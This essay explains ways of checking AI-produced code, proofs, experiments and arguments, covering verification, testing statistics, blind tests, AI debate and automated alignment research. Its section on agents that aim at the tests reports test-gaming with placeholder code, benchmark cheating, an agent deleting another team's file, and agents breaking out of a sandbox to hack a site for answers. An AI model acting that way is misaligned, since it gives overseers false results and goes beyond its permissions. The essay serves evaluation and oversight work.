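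"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Six of the bugs in CompCert were in its front end, which its developers had not verified. One of them affected a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the compiled code returned false. Two more bugs came from the developers' mathematical description of a processor, which left out a size limit on a number in one instruction.

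Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stage, which rearranges code to make it faster, but found bugs in that stage of every other compiler. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to part of the front end. By early 2011, the version under development was the only compiler in the study that had no known errors of compiling a program incorrectly, after Csmith had tested it for about six years of processor time. Csmith did not generate strings, recursion or calculations with decimals, so these results don't show how CompCert handles them.

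Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make a tool pass an incorrect program |
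| Code linking the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | The server assumed that each request arrives in one piece, and crashed when one didn't |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes. All three systems were research prototypes, so the exact numbers matter less than where the bugs were. The parts with the bugs were typically a few hundred lines out of tens of thousands, short enough for a person to read.

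Ten AI agents wrote a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes quotes one of the main theorems, that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, so the agents needed other theorems about the compression method itself.

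kirancodes removed the proofs, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and told Claude to look for bugs. Claude ran the code about 106 million times on generated inputs, a technique known as fuzzing. It found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a file with a false size in its header could crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads headers. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses and every proof about such a program takes for granted.

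### When AI writes the specification

AI agents can now prove a good deal of code correct when people supply the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects. Ten were too hard for every agent, even when the agents started with working code. Such failures do little harm, because an agent that can't find a proof can't pass its code off as verified.

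The agents could also submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy. While Ye and colleagues were building the test, such proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. These proofs can't expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak one is easy to satisfy.

Most programming jobs start with a vague request and no specification. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) produced a formal specification for each of 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test for coding agents. In one report, a plotting library cut off part of a chart. The specification requires the chart's frame to contain every point and to touch a point on each of its four sides. The second condition, like "the same numbers" in the sorting example, rules out a useless solution. Without it, the library could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous,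 mostly empty chart.

Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85% of the problems without a specification, judged by hidden tests. When Ma and colleagues gave it a correct specification, it fixed about 95%. Some of that gain came from being told which functions to change, since that information alone raised the figure to 88%. When Claude wrote its own specification, it did no better than without one.

A panel of AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications that Claude wrote. The rejected specifications usually described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. An agent can prove that its code meets such a specification without having fixed the problem. The auditors' verdicts are evidence rather than proof, but they correlated with the test results. Specifications failed the audit 92% of the time when Claude's fix had failed the tests and 51% of the time when it had passed.

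Ma and colleagues also used two checks that would help anyone judge a specification. They confirmed that the original, faulty code failed the specification. They also made small changes to the correct code, one at a time, and confirmed that the altered versions usually failed. If an altered program passes, the specification may be missing something.

The number of theorems an AI system has proved about a program is a poor measure of how reliable the program is. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated workflow that wrote specifications for three existing programs and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human work, so probably no one read most of the specifications carefully. The workflow also found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. That result is more convincing because people can confirm the bugs directly.

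### Comparing a new version with the old

Programmers often ask AI to rewrite a program that already works. The old version serves as the specification, because the new one should do the same thing.

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) says that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig took 11 days and would have taken three engineers about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

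The change added more than a million lines, far too many for Sumner to review, so he used Bun's existing test suite as his acceptance test. The tests are written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner accepted the new version once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped. He also read a lot of the new code alongside the original. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change and caught real bugs, although copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same mistakes.

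By July, people had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and were broken in the new one. Sumner's team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

- An instruction inside a debugging check ran in every Zig build, but Rust removed it from the released version. Part of the development server stopped updating correctly.
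- The old version ignored a leftover byte at the end of certain text files. The new one crashed.
- Claude had put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

The team also ran AI security reviews and fuzzed the code that reads files. The fuzzer ran that code 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release.

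Sumner does not describe differential testing, in which someone runs both versions on the same new inputs and investigates every difference. It would probably have caught the crash quickly, since about half of randomly generated files have an odd number of bytes. It would have caught the debugging mistake only if it compared the released builds, and the file name limit only if an input used hundreds of thousands of names. The method finds only differences that its inputs trigger, but it can use far more inputs than a handwritten test suite.

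When the two versions disagree, someone also has to judge which is right. Any of the 128 fixed bugs could make them differ, and in those cases the new version is correct. The versions can agree and both be wrong, because Claude copied at least one mistake from the Zig code into the Rust code. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which they attributed to the compilers' different designs. A line-by-line translation deliberately keeps the original design, so comparing the versions can show only that Claude preserved Bun's behaviour.

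### What a clean test run is worth

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If testers pick n of those inputs at random, the chance that the program passes every test is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate that would make a clean run only 5% likely, set this equal to 0.05:

```
(1 − p)^n       = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p)   = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p               ≈ 3/n
```

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of running n tests without a failure would be less than 5%. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the program fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

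The same rule applies to hours of operation. Aircraft designers aim for less than one failure in a billion flying hours in systems whose failure would probably cause a crash. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years, without a failure.

Software can run in many places at once, so a million copies could finish the testing in about four months. But each copy would have to run under realistic conditions that differ from the others', and if a failure led the developers to change the program, they would have to start the testing again. Combining two less reliable programs doesn't avoid the problem, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

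The rule requires much less for ordinary software, but its assumptions still matter. Bun's 1.4 million checks don't show that its failure rate is below about two in a million, because people chose the tests, many of them check similar things, and Claude kept changing the code until they passed. The tests have some value, but they are not a random sample of how people use Bun.

The rule also fails when an attacker chooses the input. The memory error in Lean's runtime occurred when a program asked for a block of memory so large that adding 24 bytes made the size too big for 64 bits. Only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes cause this error. A tester who picked sizes at random would need about 770 quadrillion tries, on average, to hit one, while an attacker who has read the code could pick one on the first try.

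### Agents that aim at the tests

An agent that can see the tests could write a program that looks up the expected answers in a table. The program would pass all n tests, and the rule would put its failure rate below 3/n, although it might fail on every other input. Less blatant shortcuts have the same effect. During the Bun port, Sumner's workflow required Claude to make all the code compile, and Claude began substituting empty placeholders for functions that had errors. Sumner noticed and changed the reviewers' instructions.

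The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. In one run, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

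These rates may not carry over to other kinds of work, but they vary enough to matter when choosing a model. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a company whose agents completed 1,000 tasks a day would get about eight dishonest results daily, with nothing to distinguish them from the honest ones.

Hiding the tests helps only if agents can't get the answers another way. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it wasn't meant to have, and gives SWE-bench Verified as one example. Ma and colleagues removed the version history from each project because it would have contained the fix. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами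 набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

Wrong code can also pass weak tests when the AI has not tried to cheat. Ma and colleagues had an AI auditor examine the 425 fixes by Claude that had passed SWE-bench's hidden tests. For 134 of them, nearly a third, the auditor wrote a new test that the correct fix passed and Claude's failed. (The paper's figure of about a quarter is the share of all 500 problems.) Some of the new tests may check behaviour that the problem report didn't specify, so the true share of wrong fixes could be lower.

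Testers can make it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the tests by generating new random inputs after the agent has submitted the code, as Freivalds's test does for matrices. They should also run the final tests somewhere the agent cannot reach. Ye and colleagues copy only the parts an agent was allowed to write into a fresh version of the project, then grade that version.

### Bugs that no general test reveals

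A fuzzer can look for crashes and memory errors in almost any program, because these are faults whatever the program is for. Logic bugs are harder to find. A shop's website that applies a discount twice still runs normally, and a tester can recognise the mistake only by knowing the correct price.

The security company Trail of Bits spent six months preparing to review Miden, a platform on which people hold digital funds. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the company's staff had AI agents build analysis tools and a Lean model of the system. The tools revealed that part of the code never checked a value supplied from outside, so an attacker could have forged signatures and stolen money without crashing the program. The Lean work also produced 95 proofs about Miden's core library. AI has made it practical to build such tools for a single review, which used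 to be too expensive.

Testing general properties takes less work than testing particular answers. A tester can generate thousands of random lists of numbers and check that a sorting function returns each one in order with the same numbers, without working out any answer in advance. At a 2025 workshop, Anthropic presented an AI agent that finds such properties itself. It reads the function names, comments and documentation, infers what the code should do, and writes tests to check that it does.

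This can find logic bugs in programs that have never had a specification, but the agent has to guess what the programmer intended. If the documentation is wrong or the agent misunderstands it, a test may fail on correct code. Someone can settle that by looking at the failure. A property the agent never thought of is a worse problem, because it produces no failure to look at. Claude's specifications in the SWE-Proof study had the same weakness.

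### Proofs about effects in the world

A specification for code usually describes what the program outputs. People who use AI for something dangerous may care more about what happens next. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that developers should provide proofs about such effects. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
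- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model might describe how quickly insulin, food and exercise can change a patient's blood sugar. The safety specification might be that blood sugar never falls dangerously low. A proof would then cover every patient whose responses stay within the model's ranges. The guarantee could also be a limit on the probability of harm.

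The main objection is that nobody can specify the world. The systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied needed only a model of a computer network, which engineers understand far better than the human body. One of them, Chapar, still relied on the assumption that the network never loses or repeats a message. It sent messages by a method that can do both, so users could see out-of-date or inconsistent data even though the proof was valid. No one knows how to model the effects of an AI assistant on the millions of people it talks to, and there is no agreed formula for harm.

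This objection currently seems decisive for a general-purpose assistant, but it is much weaker for narrow systems such as the pump, where researchers can measure how patients respond and choose cautious ranges. A developer can also avoid much of the modelling by limiting what the AI system can do. For example, a small, separate program could block any dose above a doctor's limit, whatever the AI system recommends. Proving that this program works is an ordinary software problem, much like proving that the sorting function works, and the proof would hold even if the AI system were badly wrong. The proof would not show that the doctor's limit is safe, because that depends on how patients respond to insulin. Only measurements can show whether the limit, or a world model, is right.

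## Accepting AI-run experiments and data analyses

Suppose an AI agent runs a field trial and reports that a new fertiliser raises wheat yields by 10%. It supplies the harvest weight from every plot and the code that compared the weights. A program can confirm that the weights in the file give a difference of 10%, but not that the fertiliser works, because a faulty scale could have produced the same file. A program that checks only the file will return the same result whether the fertiliser works or the scale was faulty, so it will be wrong in one of those cases.

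This is why an empirical claim, one that depends on observing the world, has no certificate. A formal proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, whereas the file only records the evidence for the fertiliser, which is in the field. Asking the agent for more output doesn't help, because that output could depend on the same faulty scale.

An analysis that starts from the wrong data can reach a worthless conclusion even if every later calculation is correct. Anthropic gives an example from biology, in which an agent looks up positions in the wrong version of a genome.

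### Four ways to check an experiment

People can check an experiment in four ways, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Re-run the code on the same data | Invented or mistyped results, missing files | Mistakes in the code, which recur on every run |
| Re-analyse the raw data with new code | Mistakes in the code, results that depend on one doubtful choice | Bad data |
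| Repeat the experiment | Luck, faulty equipment, invented data | Flaws in the design, which the repeat copies |
| Predict results that nobody has seen | Explanations that fit only the old data | Failures in cases unlike the ones predicted |

In the fertiliser trial, re-running the code would show whether it produces the reported 10%. Someone who wrote new code to analyse the raw weights might also notice that the agent had left out a dozen "waterlogged" plots, and that the effect disappears when those plots are included. Neither check would reveal the faulty scale, but a second trial with a different scale probably would.

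A second trial could repeat a flaw in the first trial's design. If the agent dissolved the fertiliser in water, the fertilised plots also got more water, which might explain the bigger harvest. Every repeat that followed the same instructions would then show the same 10% increase. But if the fertiliser itself works, dry pellets should raise yields too. A researcher who predicts this before the harvest can then test it, and the result could count against the fertiliser in a way that the repeats could not.

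In published research, stronger checks can reveal problems that re-running the code misses. Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined 110 papers in economics and political science. Re-running the code reproduced the results of more than 85% of them, yet about a quarter of the papers contained coding errors. When the team tried 5,511 alternative analyses, the original result held up in about 70% of them.

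Repeating experiments can cast even more doubt on published results. In 2015 a large project reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, meaning ones that chance alone would seldom produce, but only 36% of the repeats did. Some repeats may have failed because the participants or the setting differed, so the failures don't prove that the original findings were false, but they do show that a published result was much less certain than it looked.

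### AI agents that repeat published analyses

Checks like these take a lot of work. According to *PaperRepro* (2026), it took 347 researchers to check the 110 papers, and the psychology project lasted more than five years. The paper describes a system of AI agents that does some of this checking automatically.

AI systems are starting to take over the first two checks. The most basic task is to repair old code so that it runs. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) plants realistic errors in studies that already worked, then tests whether AI can fix the code and recover the original results.

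*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in some tests with access to the original paper. The original paper contains the numbers the agent should get, so a match is less convincing when the agent has access to it.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) used a system that extracted a description of the methods from each paper. It gave the agents this description and the original data, but not the paper, its results or its code. The agents wrote their own analysis, and a program then compared their results with the published ones, one table cell at a time.

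Across 48 papers, the agents recovered most of the published results, though some models did much better than others. Some mismatches came from the agents' mistakes and others from necessary details missing in the papers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a paper is wrong, but it is a reason to look more closely.

People had already reproduced all 48 papers, so the experiment measured how often agents confirm reproducible results. Anyone using agents to screen new research also needs to know how often they catch results that can't be reproduced. Even a perfect agent would check only the analysis, since it starts from the data the original researchers collected.

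### AlphaFold's blind test

A blind test is the closest thing in empirical research to a proof checker. The predictor cannot see the answer, and scorers can grade the prediction without knowing how it was made.

CASP is a blind test of predictions of protein shapes, held every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which usually folds into a particular shape. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. CASP's organisers find proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or will soon measure. They give the teams only the order of each protein's amino acids, and the teams submit their predictions before the shapes become public. The assessors score the entries without knowing which team sent them.

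The main score measures how many amino acids are close to their true positions. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so percentages of 80, 90, 98 and 100 give a score of 92.

At the fourteenth CASP, a 2020 contest in predicting protein shapes, DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4. The organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Nobody could follow how AlphaFold arrived at a particular shape, because its calculation uses many millions of numbers learned in training.

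Biologists used AlphaFold's predictions anyway, and they had good reasons. The competition had tested it on dozens of proteins whose shapes it could not have looked up. AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, so users can see which parts are doubtful, and researchers can test whether the parts with high scores are more accurate.

Researchers could sometimes check an individual AlphaFold prediction against data they already had. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen, and his team had tried for about a decade to work out one protein's shape from X-ray measurements. Starting from AlphaFold's prediction, they found the shape in half an hour. A badly wrong prediction would not have fitted the measurements, so in this case the X-ray data provided a strong check.

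A good record in a blind test is evidence only about cases like the ones in the test. The 2020 CASP results were mainly about the shapes of single proteins, so they are much less informative about how a protein changes when a drug attaches to it. Later comparisons with laboratory data also found mistakes in some parts of predicted structures that AlphaFold had marked as very reliable. Someone designing a drug around one small pocket in a protein would still want to measure that pocket.

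AI systems have since moved from predicting proteins to designing new ones, which people can test by making them. Anthropic reports that two of its models, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, designed proteins to attach to 15 targets with little human help. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the rate varied from 90% for one target to 0% for another. That overall rate is impressive if a laboratory can test every design, but it's a poor reason to trust an untested design, especially for a new target.

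### A hundred useless methods

Blind tests lose their value if someone takes them repeatedly and reports only the best result. Researchers often call a result significant if it would occur by luck less than 5% of the time. A useless method therefore has a 95% chance of failing the test. If an agent tries 100 useless methods, and luck affects each one separately:

```
chance that all 100 fail          = 0.95^100 ≈ 0.006
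chance that at least one passes   = 1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994
```

The agent has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one method that looks good, and on average it will find five. If it reports only one of them, with correct code and real data, a reader who re-runs the analysis will get the same significant result.

A complete log of the runs partly solves this problem. A reader who sees that five of 100 methods passed a test at the 5% significance level knows that luck alone would produce about that many. The reader can also require each method to pass at the 0.05% level, which lowers the chance that any of 100 useless methods passes to about 4.9%. The log has to include abandoned runs and repeats, so a separate program should write it rather than the agent.

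A log can't show which of the five successes, if any, is real. To check, researchers set aside some data, called a held-out test set, before the search begins. The agent picks its best method and tries it once on this data. A useless method then has only a 5% chance of passing, however many methods the agent tried earlier. If the agent tries all five successes instead, the chance that at least one useless method passes rises to about 23%. If it can see the held-out results and keep searching, it may again find a useless method that passes by chance.

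Picking the method with the highest score also exaggerates the results of methods that do work. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, but luck typically moves each score up or down by two points. The highest score will be about five points too high on average. Testing the winner on fresh data removes this exaggeration but will not reveal a fault that affects both sets of data, such as the faulty scale.

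### Ten alignment failures

These precautions become essential because AI agents can run so many experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to look for ways to train ten alignment failures out of language models. Alignment failures are behaviours that go against the developers' wishes. The ten included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

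For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about existing methods, chose one to try and wrote the code. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for testing. The agent received scores from three to five tests but never saw the test questions.

For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect one, and scored the new training by the share of that gap it closed. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three tests scores 60%, while one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores 0, although its ordinary average is also 60%. This rewards methods that change the behaviour itself, since a trick that works on only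 one test scores 0. The testing program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Before each run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method without any results. The system then locked the paper so the agent could not change its explanation to fit the outcome. A second AI model compared the paper with the code. Chen and colleagues also logged all 1,601 methods, and a monitor flagged 39 for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had tested the same method again to try for a higher score by chance. One agent accurately described this selection problem as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

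Each failure also had a held-out test that the agents did not know about and could not open. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest in the search also beat the untrained model on this test. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the held-out test. That choice could have favoured a lucky method, so they needed another test that had not been used to make it.

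They used Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with human researchers is less convincing. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. In its announcement, Anthropic highlighted deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

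But the human researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the two results as directly comparable. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods quickly and cheaply, but it doesn't show that an agent's first idea is better than an expert's. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

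People could accept the main results because they had decided in advance what would count as success. They did not have to do the much harder work of understanding why a method worked or judging whether a proposal was promising. Many research questions have no measure of success that people can set in advance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research on those questions could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

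Even good measures support only the conclusion that the methods reduced these ten failures, as these tests measure them, in the models that Chen and colleagues trained. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through extended training on other tasks, and the methods may have harmed abilities that the three checks did not cover.

Chen and colleagues also had an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was searching for high Petri scores, so its result is weaker evidence than the earlier Petri results, which came from a test that nobody had used to choose the method.

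### A new enzyme system and the dispute over its origin

People can sometimes check a finding more easily than they can check the account of how an AI system made it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar row of repeats.

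*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude agents went through a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins in 21.5 hours. They scored 3,564 candidates and wrote 19 reports for people to review. While reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing its report, it counted the repeats and looked for anything similar among known systems and in published papers.

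A biologist who has the DNA sequence can count the repeats without trusting Claude. The large number of candidates matters less here than in a search for statistically significant results, because the repeats are either in the sequence or not. Counting them doesn't show what they do. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system was for.

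Some biologists thought "discovery" was too strong a word. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises a widely shared post in which one of them argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. This is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it is no reason to doubt that the repeats exist.

A second dispute was about where the finding came from. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. The team had studied the enzymes for four years without publishing its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports Mestre's concern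 that Anthropic had trained later models on the research his team had shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

If Mestre's team saw the same repeats first, the finding is more credible, because two groups have now reported it. This counts as independent confirmation only if no information passed between the groups.

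Outsiders have no good way to check whether a model's training prepared it to make a discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues rely on transcripts of the agents' sessions and on signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These are good evidence of how the agent noticed the repeats during the search, but they can't rule out that something in its training had prepared it to look there. Running the search again would not help, because a model that had learned about the repeats in training would find them again.

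It is also unclear how much people contributed. Bot Mutiny points out that the announcement credited the scientists with only the first prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report likewise says that the search ran without human intervention, but it says its authors directed the later analysis, with Claude writing and running the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

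A biologist who wants to study the enzyme can start from the DNA and largely ignore this dispute, but a laboratory deciding whether to leave its next search to Claude needs to know what Claude would find without help from the scientists or from anyone's unpublished work. The laboratory could test this by giving Claude and a group of specialists the same newly sequenced viruses, which nobody has analysed, and having each search them separately before seeing the other's results.

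## Accepting AI arguments that cannot be formalised

Suppose a coastal city asks an AI system when to build a new flood barrier, and the system recommends waiting ten years. Its 60-page argument relies on tide records, a cost calculation, the software that will close the gates, and the claim that the risk of a flood in the meantime is acceptable. People can at least partly check the records, calculation and software with the methods described so far. But no program can check whether the risk is acceptable, because that is a judgement.

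Much of the advice that people want from AI rests on premises that cannot be formalised. A business strategy depends on how competitors will react. An argument that a new technology is safe assumes that nobody has overlooked a serious danger, and the value of a research proposal depends on the hunch behind it. A person has to judge these premises, often with only the AI system's own arguments for them as evidence.

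### Checking the logic of Gödel's argument for God

A computer can check part of an argument even when the argument is about God. In notes that appeared in the early 1970s, the logician Kurt Gödel tried to prove that God exists. He defined a God-like being as one that has every "positive" property. He didn't explain in detail what makes a property positive, but gave axioms about such properties, including that existing necessarily is positive.

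In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) translated the logician Dana Scott's version of the proof into a form that proof assistants could check. The software confirmed that Scott's conclusion follows from his axioms. It also found that Gödel's original axioms and definitions contradict one another, which nobody had noticed in about 40 years, according to their paper *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*.

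The mistake is in Gödel's definition of an essence. He called a property an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially implies every other property, just as "every unicorn in this room is blue" is true of a room with no unicorns. It is therefore an essence of everything. Gödel also held that a thing exists necessarily only if each of its essences must belong to something. Being different from itself can't belong to anything, so nothing can exist necessarily. But his axioms imply that something could exist necessarily, because they make necessary existence a positive property and imply that each positive property could belong to something.

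Scott's version avoids the contradiction because he required a thing to have its own essence. In *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo say he added this requirement for cosmetic reasons. Leo-II, the program that found the contradiction, produced a proof that took people a long time to understand.

The contradiction proves that Gödel's original premises can't all be true. The successful check of Scott's version shows only that anyone who accepts his axioms must accept his conclusion that God exists. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote in 2013 that critical discussion of the axioms "remains a human responsibility".

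Software can help with that discussion by working out what else the axioms imply. Scott's axioms imply that everything true is necessarily true, so a coin that landed heads could not have landed tails. Anyone who thinks it could have must reject at least one axiom. Software also helped researchers find a much simpler version of the argument, which *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an article in the journal Zygon, explains. It needs three axioms:

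1. The empty property, which nothing has, is not positive.
2. Any property that a positive property implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is a positive property.

If no God-like being existed, being God-like would trivially imply the empty property. The empty property would then be positive, which contradicts the first axiom, so a God-like being exists. The proof is now so short that readers can see how much the axioms assume. Someone who doubts that God exists has little reason to accept all three.

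Formal checks have also settled disputes between philosophers. The logician Petr Hájek claimed that two axioms in a later version of Gödel's argument followed from the others. Two critics replied that this was true under only one reading of "exists", and Hájek apparently accepted their reply. The software showed that he had been right under both readings, so he had apparently been persuaded to give up a correct claim.

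In *Demodalising Gödel's God* (August 2026), Benzmüller used Claude and the proof assistant Isabelle to refute a claim that Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Gomes had published that year, that any argument with a certain structure must make every truth necessary. The counterexample has only two possible worlds and one individual. The two sides can still disagree about whether the structure includes a further axiom, that positive properties are positive in every possible world. The software can't settle this because it is a question about what the structure should mean.

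### Debate between AI systems

Translating a 60-page argument into logic would take a lot of work and would not check the judgements it relies on. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a second AI system to attack the argument. The two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and each system is trained to win.

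In one of their examples, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point still in dispute, rather than compare everything about the two places.

Debate can also narrow down a dispute over a calculation that is too long for the judge to check. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 169. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it. Hers must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. If she says 95 and 74, Bob challenges the upper half, and she has to split that half in the same way. After at most ten rounds, they are arguing about a single number. Alice might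 have to insist that 999 is prime, which the judge can reject because 999 is 27 × 37.

For the primes up to a billion, 30 rounds would be enough. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle a very wide range of questions, probably far more than by checking short certificates. They offered this result only as an analogy for debates with human judges, which depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said people would have to test that claim.

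### What the experiments found

In the first tests with human debaters and judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, after two AI debaters with access to the text argued for different answers. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without any help.

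Khan and colleagues also tried a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. With this adviser, human judges were right 78% of the time and AI judges 54%. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers made the adviser more persuasive. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater defending the right answer more than its opponent.

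These results depend on the story being hidden from the judges. The debaters could quote it, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was real, so a judge could often rely on a verified passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding evidence rather than from weighing arguments.

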